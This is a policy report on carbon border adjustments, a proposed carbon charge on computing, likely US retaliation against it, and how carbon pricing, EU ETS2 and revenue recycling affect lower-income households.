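The EU describes the CBAM as a climate policy designed to be "non-discriminatory and even-handed". Jennifer Hillman, a former member of the WTO's Appellate Body, argued in *Changing Climate for Carbon Taxes* (2013) that a government could legally combine a carbon tax with a matching charge on imports. Mehling, van Asselt and colleagues also concluded in *Designing Border Carbon Adjustments for Enhanced Climate Action* (2019) that border adjustments can be legal, but stressed that their design matters. Experts cited in Law360's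 *EU Must Walk Tightrope With Carbon Tax Under WTO Rules* warn that treating all traders equally can be difficult in practice.

The safest rule for computing would be to charge foreign providers no more for carbon than comparable European data centres pay. The EU should let providers prove their own emissions, keep any mark-up on default values small and give them time to prepare. Its case would be weaker if it exempted countries for political reasons or spent the revenue on European competitors. In December 2025 the Commission proposed giving a quarter of CBAM revenue in 2028 and 2029 to European industries at risk of carbon leakage. A similar fund for European data centres would make a computing charge look protectionist.

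Rebates for exporters would add another risk, since a refund larger than the carbon cost could count as an export subsidy. Australia's review ruled out export adjustments, partly on the grounds that they were incompatible with trade law.

Two bills in the US Senate differ in whether they pair a charge on imports with a matching domestic charge. The Clean Competition Act would charge both American and foreign producers according to their carbon intensity, starting at 60 dollars a tonne. The Foreign Pollution Fee Act would charge imports without setting an economy-wide carbon price at home, which would make it much harder to defend under national treatment.

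### How the United States might respond

The best guide to how the United States would respond to a computing charge is its reaction to digital services taxes. In 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on some of the revenue that large digital companies earn from French users. The United States investigated under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose duties in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. It found that the tax discriminated against American companies, partly because the revenue thresholds spared most French ones. In July 2020 it announced 25% duties on $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, but suspended them before collecting any. In 2021 it announced and suspended similar duties on goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

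These threats have had mixed results. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. India had abolished its levy on online advertising that April. But the United Kingdom kept its tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in 2025, and France, Italy and Spain also kept collecting theirs.

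The United States has also put pressure on the CBAM. After American complaints about the burden on small businesses, the EU promised in the August 2025 joint statement to work on applying it more flexibly. That December, the US trade representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's treatment of American technology firms. It named SAP, Spotify and the French AI company Mistral among possible targets.

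A computing charge would be even easier to attack than a digital services tax, which large European companies also have to pay. It would apply only to computing outside the EU, and American companies would pay most of it. The EU could point out that providers can reduce the charge by using cleaner power, and that the United States could collect the money itself by pricing carbon. Neither argument is likely to persuade an administration that opposes carbon pricing.

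The likely revenue is small compared with what the EU could lose. In the earlier example, the charge raised 295 million euros a year. The United States could raise about as much with 25% duties on about 1.2 billion euros of European goods, and it has threatened France with duties on a similar scale. But the EU sold the United States about 530 billion euros of goods in 2024, and one extra percentage point of duty on all of them would raise 5.3 billion euros a year, or 18 times the revenue from the charge. American buyers would bear some of that cost. Even so, the threat of tariffs is more likely than a WTO ruling to stop the EU from imposing the charge on American computing.

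## What sudden carbon pricing does to lower-income households

A carbon price on the whole economy would noticeably affect family budgets because it raises the cost of petrol, heating, electricity and most goods, whereas a charge on computing alone would hardly affect them. If governments put the full price on every tonne at once, it would most hurt people with little savings and no quick alternative to their car or heating, such as tenants who can turn down the thermostat but can't replace the landlord's boiler.

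A higher carbon price increases what a household eventually pays for each tonne of emissions. Introducing the price suddenly causes a separate problem, because the household can cut fewer tonnes before it has to pay in full.

### A carbon price of 100 euros a tonne

A household with an income of 15,000 euros a year might cause 8 tonnes of emissions a year through its fuel, electricity and shopping. If sellers pass on the whole cost, a carbon price of 100 euros a tonne costs the household 800 euros a year, or 5.3% of its income. A household that earns 90,000 euros and causes 20 tonnes pays 2,000 euros, or 2.2%. The richer household pays more, but the price is regressive because it takes a larger share of the poorer household's income.

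The government has collected 2,800 euros. If it splits this equally between the two households, each gets 1,400 euros, so the poorer one gains 600 euros overall and the richer one loses 600. Both still save 100 euros for every tonne they cut, because the payment doesn't depend on how much they emit.

Equal payments don't protect everyone on a low income. A rural household might also earn 15,000 euros but cause 18 tonnes of emissions, because it heats an old house with oil and drives a long way to work. It pays 1,800 euros, so a payment of 1,400 leaves it 400 euros short. If the government sends the money only at the end of the year, the household has to cover the full 1,800 euros until then.

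### Phasing in the price over five years

The government could instead start at 20 euros and add 20 each year, reaching 100 in the fifth year. The table shows what the poorer household in the example would pay, before any rebate, if its gas boiler broke down at the end of the second year and a heat pump then cut its emissions from 8 tonnes to 5.

| Year | Cost if the price starts at 100 euros | Phased-in price | Cost with the phase-in |
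|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 20 | 160 |
| 2 | 800 | 40 | 320 |
| 3 | 500 | 60 | 300 |
| 4 | 500 | 80 | 400 |
| 5 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| **Total** | **3,100** | | **1,680** |

The household pays at most 500 euros in any year instead of 800, because it replaces the boiler before the price gets high. If it still had the boiler in year five, the phase-in would only have delayed the 800-euro annual cost until then.

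Five years is also a short time for households to replace boilers and cars. Boilers last 15 to 20 years, so only a quarter to a third of households would normally replace one in that time. Poorer households tend to buy cars second-hand, so they have to wait for richer ones to sell cleaner models. Többen (2023) notes that the technology available to poor households is often less efficient and that they can invest very little in anything better.

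A slow start can reduce what some low-income households gain at first. With equal payments, the poorer household in the example gains 600 euros a year from the full price but only 120 in the first year of the phase-in, because a lower price raises less money to share out. The rural household's first-year loss shrinks from 400 euros to 80. A phase-in therefore mainly helps poor households with high emissions. If the government keeps the revenue, a phase-in helps everyone.

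### Where carbon prices are regressive

Carbon prices tend to be regressive in rich countries but often aren't in poor ones. The broadest evidence comes from Missbach and Steckel's *The heterogeneous effects of climate policy on households* (June 2026), which combines spending surveys of 1.7 million households in 88 countries with estimates of the carbon dioxide released in making and using what people buy. If poor households cause more emissions per dollar spent than rich ones, a carbon price takes a larger share of their budgets.

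By this measure, a carbon price would hit the poorest fifth harder than the richest fifth in 49 of the 88 countries, including all of the 24 richest. In 19 of the 20 poorest countries, it would hit the richest fifth harder. Many of the poorest people there have no car and cook with wood or charcoal, whose emissions the study doesn't count.

The effect on poorer households also depends on what the government prices. Higher electricity costs would burden poorer households more than richer ones in 61 countries, while a price on transport would burden richer households more in 60. An earlier meta-analysis by Ohlendorf and colleagues, which Missbach and Steckel cite, likewise found that carbon pricing was less regressive for transport and in lower-income countries.

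Income is a poor guide to which households lose from carbon pricing. On average, 95% of the variation in households' carbon intensity was within income groups rather than between them. A statistical model that predicted each household's carbon intensity from its total spending explained 6% of the variation on average. Adding details such as car ownership, location and cooking fuel raised this to 24%. In Jordan it rose from 3% to 58%, but in Bulgaria the fuller model explained only 1%, partly because the survey recorded so little about each household.

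These estimates describe the first months of a carbon price, before anyone has changed their heating or their car. They use surveys from 2010 to 2019 and technology from 2017, so they miss the recent spread of heat pumps and electric cars. They also leave out effects on wages and jobs.

### What happened when carbon prices jumped

Sudden carbon pricing may affect lower-income households more through jobs and wages than through energy bills, according to Diego Känzig's *The Unequal Economic Consequences of Carbon Pricing* (2023). Recessions lower both carbon prices and incomes, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of carbon pricing. To get around this, Känzig collected 114 announcements between 2005 and 2019 that changed the supply of EU allowances, such as court rulings and decisions to delay auctions. He measured how far allowance prices moved right after each announcement, then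 used those unexpected price changes to estimate the effects on the economy over the following years.

A carbon-pricing surprise big enough to raise energy prices by 1% cut emissions by about 0.75% at its peak. It lowered total output by about 0.3% and raised unemployment by 0.15 percentage points. Energy is around a tenth of European household spending, so a 1% rise in its price should reduce other consumption by no more than 0.1%, but the fall was about 0.3%. Känzig attributes the remaining two-thirds to lost income, because when people spend less in shops and restaurants, others lose jobs or working hours.

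To see who lost most, he used a British survey covering more than 120,000 households over twenty years. He added up three years of effects and expressed the total as a percentage of one quarter's income or spending.

| Effect over three years | Poorest quarter | Middle half | Richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending that goes on energy | 9.5% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Income | −4.9% | −2.0% | −3.0% |
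| Everyday spending other than energy | −3.5% | −1.8% | −0.9% |
| Income, pounds per person | −182 | −129 | −318 |

The 4.9% drop in income was temporary, and it amounts to 182 pounds per person over three years, or about 0.4% of what the poorest group earned in that time. That is still a large loss for a 1% rise in energy prices. A sudden carbon price of 100 euros a tonne would add about 23 cents to a litre of petrol and 2 cents to a kilowatt-hour of gas, which is more than 10% of what Europeans typically pay. If the effects grew in proportion, a 10% rise in energy prices would cost the poorest group about 4% of its income over three years. This is only a rough indication, because nobody has observed a jump that large.

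The richest group lost more money but barely cut its everyday spending, presumably because it had savings. The poorest group's losses came mostly from the industries its members worked in. About half had jobs in industries that suffer when customers cut back, such as retail, hospitality and construction, compared with 18% of the richest group. Only a tenth of the poorest group worked in energy-intensive industries.

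The difference in spending cuts between the poorest and richest groups is large but statistically weak. Studies of carbon taxes have mostly found little effect on output or jobs, and Missbach and Steckel note that studies that include economy-wide effects tend to find carbon pricing less regressive. Känzig thinks his results differ from those of the carbon-tax studies because of which industries the EU market covers and how the market works. Households also received almost none of the market's auction money directly. Because Känzig studied surprises, his results can't show how much less harm a price announced years ahead would do.

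### The French and Canadian carbon taxes

France meant its carbon tax to rise gradually. It began at 7 euros a tonne in 2014 and reached 44.60 euros in 2018, with 86.20 euros planned for 2022. In 2018 the government was also raising diesel tax towards the petrol rate and oil prices were climbing, so drivers saw one large rise at the pump. Most of the carbon tax revenue went into the general budget, and the government had just cut taxes on wealth.

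In November 2018, hundreds of thousands of people in yellow safety vests, the *gilets jaunes*, blocked roads across France. Many lived in small towns and depended on their cars. The government cancelled the carbon tax increase planned for January 2019, and the rate stayed at 44.60 euros per tonne of CO2. When Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre later asked French people about a carbon tax that returned the revenue in equal payments, most rejected it, and most overestimated how much they would lose.

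Canada returned about 90% of the revenue from its national charge on fuels to households, in amounts that depended on province and family size. The charge started at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne of emissions in 2019 and rose in yearly steps to 80 in 2024. A family of four in Ontario got 1,120 dollars in the last full year, enough to cover the charge on 14 tonnes of fuel emissions. Canada's parliamentary budget office found that most families received more than they paid in carbon charges, though the balance was worse when the office included lost wages and profits.

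The charge became deeply unpopular anyway. Drivers saw it whenever they filled up, but the rebate arrived every three months as a bank deposit that many didn't recognise. In 2023 the government exempted heating oil, used mostly in the Atlantic provinces, which undermined its claim that the rebate already protected people. Soon after becoming prime minister, Mark Carney ended the consumer charge from 1 April 2025 but kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters.

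Canada's experience is more worrying for supporters of carbon pricing than France's. France didn't include rebates, so its failure isn't evidence against them. Canada raised its carbon price gradually and paid a rebate that left most families ahead on direct costs, but voters still turned against the policy.

### The EU's carbon price on heating and road fuel

The EU plans to start a second emissions trading system, ETS2, for road transport, buildings and some smaller industry. According to the Climate Change Advisory Council's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2025), an Irish factsheet updated in October 2026, companies that supply petrol, heating oil, gas and coal will have to surrender allowances, and households will pay through fuel prices. The EU aims to cut these emissions to 42% below their 2005 level by 2030. By 2023, emissions from buildings had fallen 32%, but those from transport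 only 5%.

The EU postponed the start of ETS2 from 2027 to 2028 in a climate law that governments adopted in March 2026, according to ICAP's *EU officially adopts the 2040 climate target* (2026). Early auctions are still due in 2027.

Governments have also strengthened the controls on allowance prices in ETS2, the EU carbon market due to launch in 2028. If an allowance costs more than 45 euros in 2020 prices (about 60 euros today), the EU will release 40 million extra allowances from a reserve, twice as many as under the old rules. Ministers approved the change in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve* (2026) adds that the EU can do this twice a year, releasing up to 80 million allowances.

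Adding 80 million allowances would not cap the price. ETS2 will cover about a billion tonnes a year, so they would increase the supply by around 8%. That should limit a brief spike but might not hold the price down if households are slow to change their heating and cars. At 60 euros a tonne, a household that burns 15,000 kilowatt-hours of gas and 1,000 litres of petrol a year would pay about 320 euros a year in carbon charges before VAT.

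The Social Climate Fund is meant to help people who can't easily afford carbon pricing. *Commission welcomes agreement on key safeguards for the new emissions trading system* (European Commission, 2026) describes it as support for vulnerable households, transport users and very small businesses. The fund pays for cleaner heating and transport, and for some direct income support. The 2023 law that created it allows up to 65 billion euros from 2026 to 2032, mostly from carbon auctions, and limits direct income support to 37.5% of the cost of each country's plan. Governments must add some of their own money.

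If the EU spent the whole Social Climate Fund evenly on the poorest fifth of its people, each would get about 100 euros a year. That would help, but at 60 euros a tonne, ETS2 could raise almost as much in one year as the fund can spend in seven. Whether poorer households end up better off will depend mostly on how national governments spend the rest of the revenue. The fund also needs to pay for new heating systems before the carbon price takes effect, which is difficult because most of its money comes from that price. The Commission and the European Investment Bank have therefore made up to 3 billion euros available to governments in 2026 and 2027.

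EU governments still disagree on when ETS2 should start. In late November 2026 the leaders of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia called for a delay until 2030, according to Euronews' *Visegrad Group leaders demand ETS2 delay to 2030* (2026). They cited inflation, energy prices and protests, and also wanted to postpone the first auction, planned for January (Domácí Politika's *Čtyři premiéři chtějí od Bruselu odklad ETS2 až do roku 2030* (2026)). Ekolist.cz's *Osm zemí EU odmítá další odklad systému povolenek ETS2, ukazuje dopis* (2026) lists eight countries that oppose any further delay: Denmark, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had already written to the Commission's president, "I reject further changes", according to Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026).

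The start date matters less to Germany, which has had its own carbon price on these fuels since 2021. That price started at 25 euros a tonne and reached 55 to 65 euros in 2026. An ETS2 price of 60 euros would change little for a German driver, but a Czech driver would face nearly all of it at once. The four leaders have a real problem, but a later start wouldn't solve it, because their voters would face the same jump in 2030 if nothing else changed. A national carbon price that rose a little each year until then would protect them more.

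### Which household bills a charge on computing affects

A charge on computing costs households very little compared with a carbon price on heating and petrol. The table uses the earlier estimates of what each charge would raise and assumes that companies pass on the full cost to their customers.

| Charge | Bills that go up | Average or example cost per household, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large American data centres, 80 dollars a ton | AI and cloud subscriptions, and slightly the prices of firms that use them | About 17 dollars |
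| Computing imported into the EU, 80 euros a tonne | The same, but only for services run outside the EU | About 1.50 euros |
| Whole economy, 100 euros a tonne | Petrol, heating, electricity, food and most goods | 800 euros for the poorer household above, 2,000 for the richer |

The cost would also be easy to avoid. A thousand short AI answers would incur about a cent in carbon costs, and coding agents, unlike heating, are not a necessity. Richer households and businesses probably use more paid AI, so the charge might not be regressive. The one way a data-centre charge could reach poorer households' electricity bills is if a utility spread it across all its customers, which the Clean Cloud Act would prohibit.

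However, small charges raise little money. Returning the revenue from the European border charge to the poorest fifth of households would give each household about 7 euros a year. Neither charge on computing could pay for the help that people would need under an economy-wide carbon price.

### How data centres can raise household electricity bills

Data centres can cost nearby households far more than a carbon charge on computing would. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by 27 dollars in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. If that was a monthly increase, it came to 324 dollars a year, or 2.2% of an income of 15,000 dollars.

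Much of the increase came from the capacity market on the grid that serves Ohio, Virginia and eleven other states. PJM, the grid's operator, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. As with electricity itself, the last station needed sets the price, so extra demand from data centres raises the price for everyone. It rose from 29 dollars per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to 329 dollars for the year beginning in June 2026.

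PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and planned data centres added 7.3 billion dollars to the 2026 bill. If households pay 40% of that, each pays roughly 110 dollars a year, more than six times the 17 dollars in the table. In rich countries, higher electricity costs usually hit poorer households hardest, so this added cost is the more serious problem for them.

Households may also pay for data centres that never open. Faivre and Cen point out that regulators may let a utility recover the cost of unused capacity from other customers, so a family's bill can rise even if its electricity use stays the same. Ohio limits this risk by requiring minimum payments from large data centres.

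Others think the danger is exaggerated. Yglesias argues in Slow Boring that data centres don't raise electricity prices under reasonable policies. A utility with fixed costs of 1 billion dollars a year and sales of 10 million MWh has to charge 100 dollars per MWh to cover them. If data centres buy another 2 million MWh and add 100 million dollars to those costs, the charge falls to 92 dollars. If they add 400 million dollars instead, it rises to 117 dollars.

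Growth in electricity demand can raise or lower prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases. Many grids had spare capacity in those years. The grid operator PJM is now short of capacity, so that pattern is weak evidence about prices over the next few years.

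In Europe, data centres can also raise the price of carbon. If they used an extra 50 TWh a year from gas plants, those plants would need 20 million more allowances, equal to about 2% of annual emissions in the main EU carbon market. The cap wouldn't change, so the allowance price would have to rise until other companies cut their emissions by the same amount. Pass-through estimates from Kosch and colleagues imply that each 10-euro rise in the allowance price would add 18 to 35 euros a year to the electricity bill of a household that uses 3.5 MWh. Petrol and gas heating would be unaffected, because ETS2 has separate allowances.

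An economy-wide carbon price doesn't fix the capacity problem and could raise bills in the short run. The most direct protection is to make data centres pay for the lines and power stations built to serve them. Faivre and Cen also suggest using data-centre tax revenue to lower costs for affected residents.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying a carbon price can hurt the households the delay is meant to protect. A family that buys a gas boiler in 2027 because gas still looks cheap may be using it in 2042. If the boiler emits 3 tonnes a year, a carbon price of 100 euros a tonne from 2030 would cost the family about 3,600 euros over the remaining twelve years. The eight governments that want ETS2 to start on time similarly warn that delay would prolong dependence on imported fossil fuels and jeopardise investment in clean technology, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines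 over future of carbon market* (2026).

Delay also adds to climate damage in poor countries such as Bangladesh, whose people get no payments from ETS2. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year. A sudden carbon price would cut its emissions by 10% immediately, while a five-year phase-in would cut them by 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and so on. The phase-in would allow an extra 20 million tonnes over five years. At the EPA's estimate of 190 dollars a tonne, that would cause about 3.8 billion dollars of climate damage worldwide.

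The people who suffer most from a sudden carbon price are those who can't quickly replace a car or boiler, so they also can't cut their emissions much in the first year. A phase-in therefore gives up fewer emissions cuts than the example implies, as long as people believe the price will keep rising and choose their next boiler accordingly. Postponing the whole scheme gives them no reason to do so, especially if governments have already postponed it once.

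### Ways to return the money

The choice of what to do with the revenue can matter more to a poor household than the carbon price itself. Here are the options for the 2,800 euros in the first example:

| Use of the revenue | Household earning 15,000 euros | Household earning 90,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Spend it on something else | −800 | −2,000 |
| Equal payments | +600 | −600 |
| Cut a flat income tax by 2.7 percentage points | −400 | +400 |
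| Pay all of it to the poorer household | +2,000 | −2,000 |

Many economists favor using carbon revenue to cut income taxes because lower taxes on work encourage people to work more. But most of the money would go to people with high incomes, and people too poor to pay income tax would get nothing. Cutting payroll taxes or raising tax credits for low earners would spread it more fairly, though pensioners and unemployed people could still miss out.

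Equal payments are simple and help most poor households, but not those with unusually high emissions. Missbach and Steckel conclude that neither equal payments nor payments based on income would do much for the households with the highest costs, because income explains so little of the difference in costs between households. A government could pay more to people in places without public transport, as Austria did with its climate bonus until scrapping it in 2025. If the extra money depends on where people live rather than how much fuel they buy, they still save money by using less.

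Giving more to poor households also supports the wider economy, because their spending protects other people's jobs. In Känzig's economic model, directing carbon revenue to households that spend most of any extra income reduced the total loss of consumption by around 40%, with only a modest effect on emissions cuts. But poor households are hard to find. Missbach, Steckel and Vogt-Schilb (2022) point out in *Cash transfers in the context of carbon pricing reforms* that existing cash-transfer programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean often reach them imperfectly.

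Grants for heat pumps and insulation are the only option here that lowers a household's carbon costs instead of covering them every year. A grant that cuts a household's emissions by 3 tonnes a year saves it 300 euros a year at a carbon price of 100 euros per tonne. But grants take years to reach everyone, and homeowners with savings usually get them first. Tenants need a different rule because their landlords choose the boiler. Since 2023, German landlords have had to pay part of the carbon cost of heating, up to 95% in the least efficient homes, which gives them a reason to replace the boiler.

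A gradual schedule costs the government nothing to administer, and it works well with grants because there is time for the grants to reach people. The American bills in Windorf and Ye's comparison differ greatly in how quickly they raise the carbon price. One starts at 40 dollars a tonne and adds 5% a year on top of inflation, so it would take about 19 years to reach 100 dollars in today's money. It also abolishes federal fuel taxes, which would reduce the initial rise in pump prices, but it spends most of its revenue on infrastructure.

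Senator Dick Durbin's bill takes the opposite approach, starting at 75 dollars and passing 100 within three years. That would be a shock for a household with a long commute. But from 2028 the bill sets aside 75% of the revenue mainly for payments to low- and middle-income households, and it funds rebates starting the year before the charge begins. Taxpayers would have to cover those early payments, but families would receive money before their fuel bills went up.
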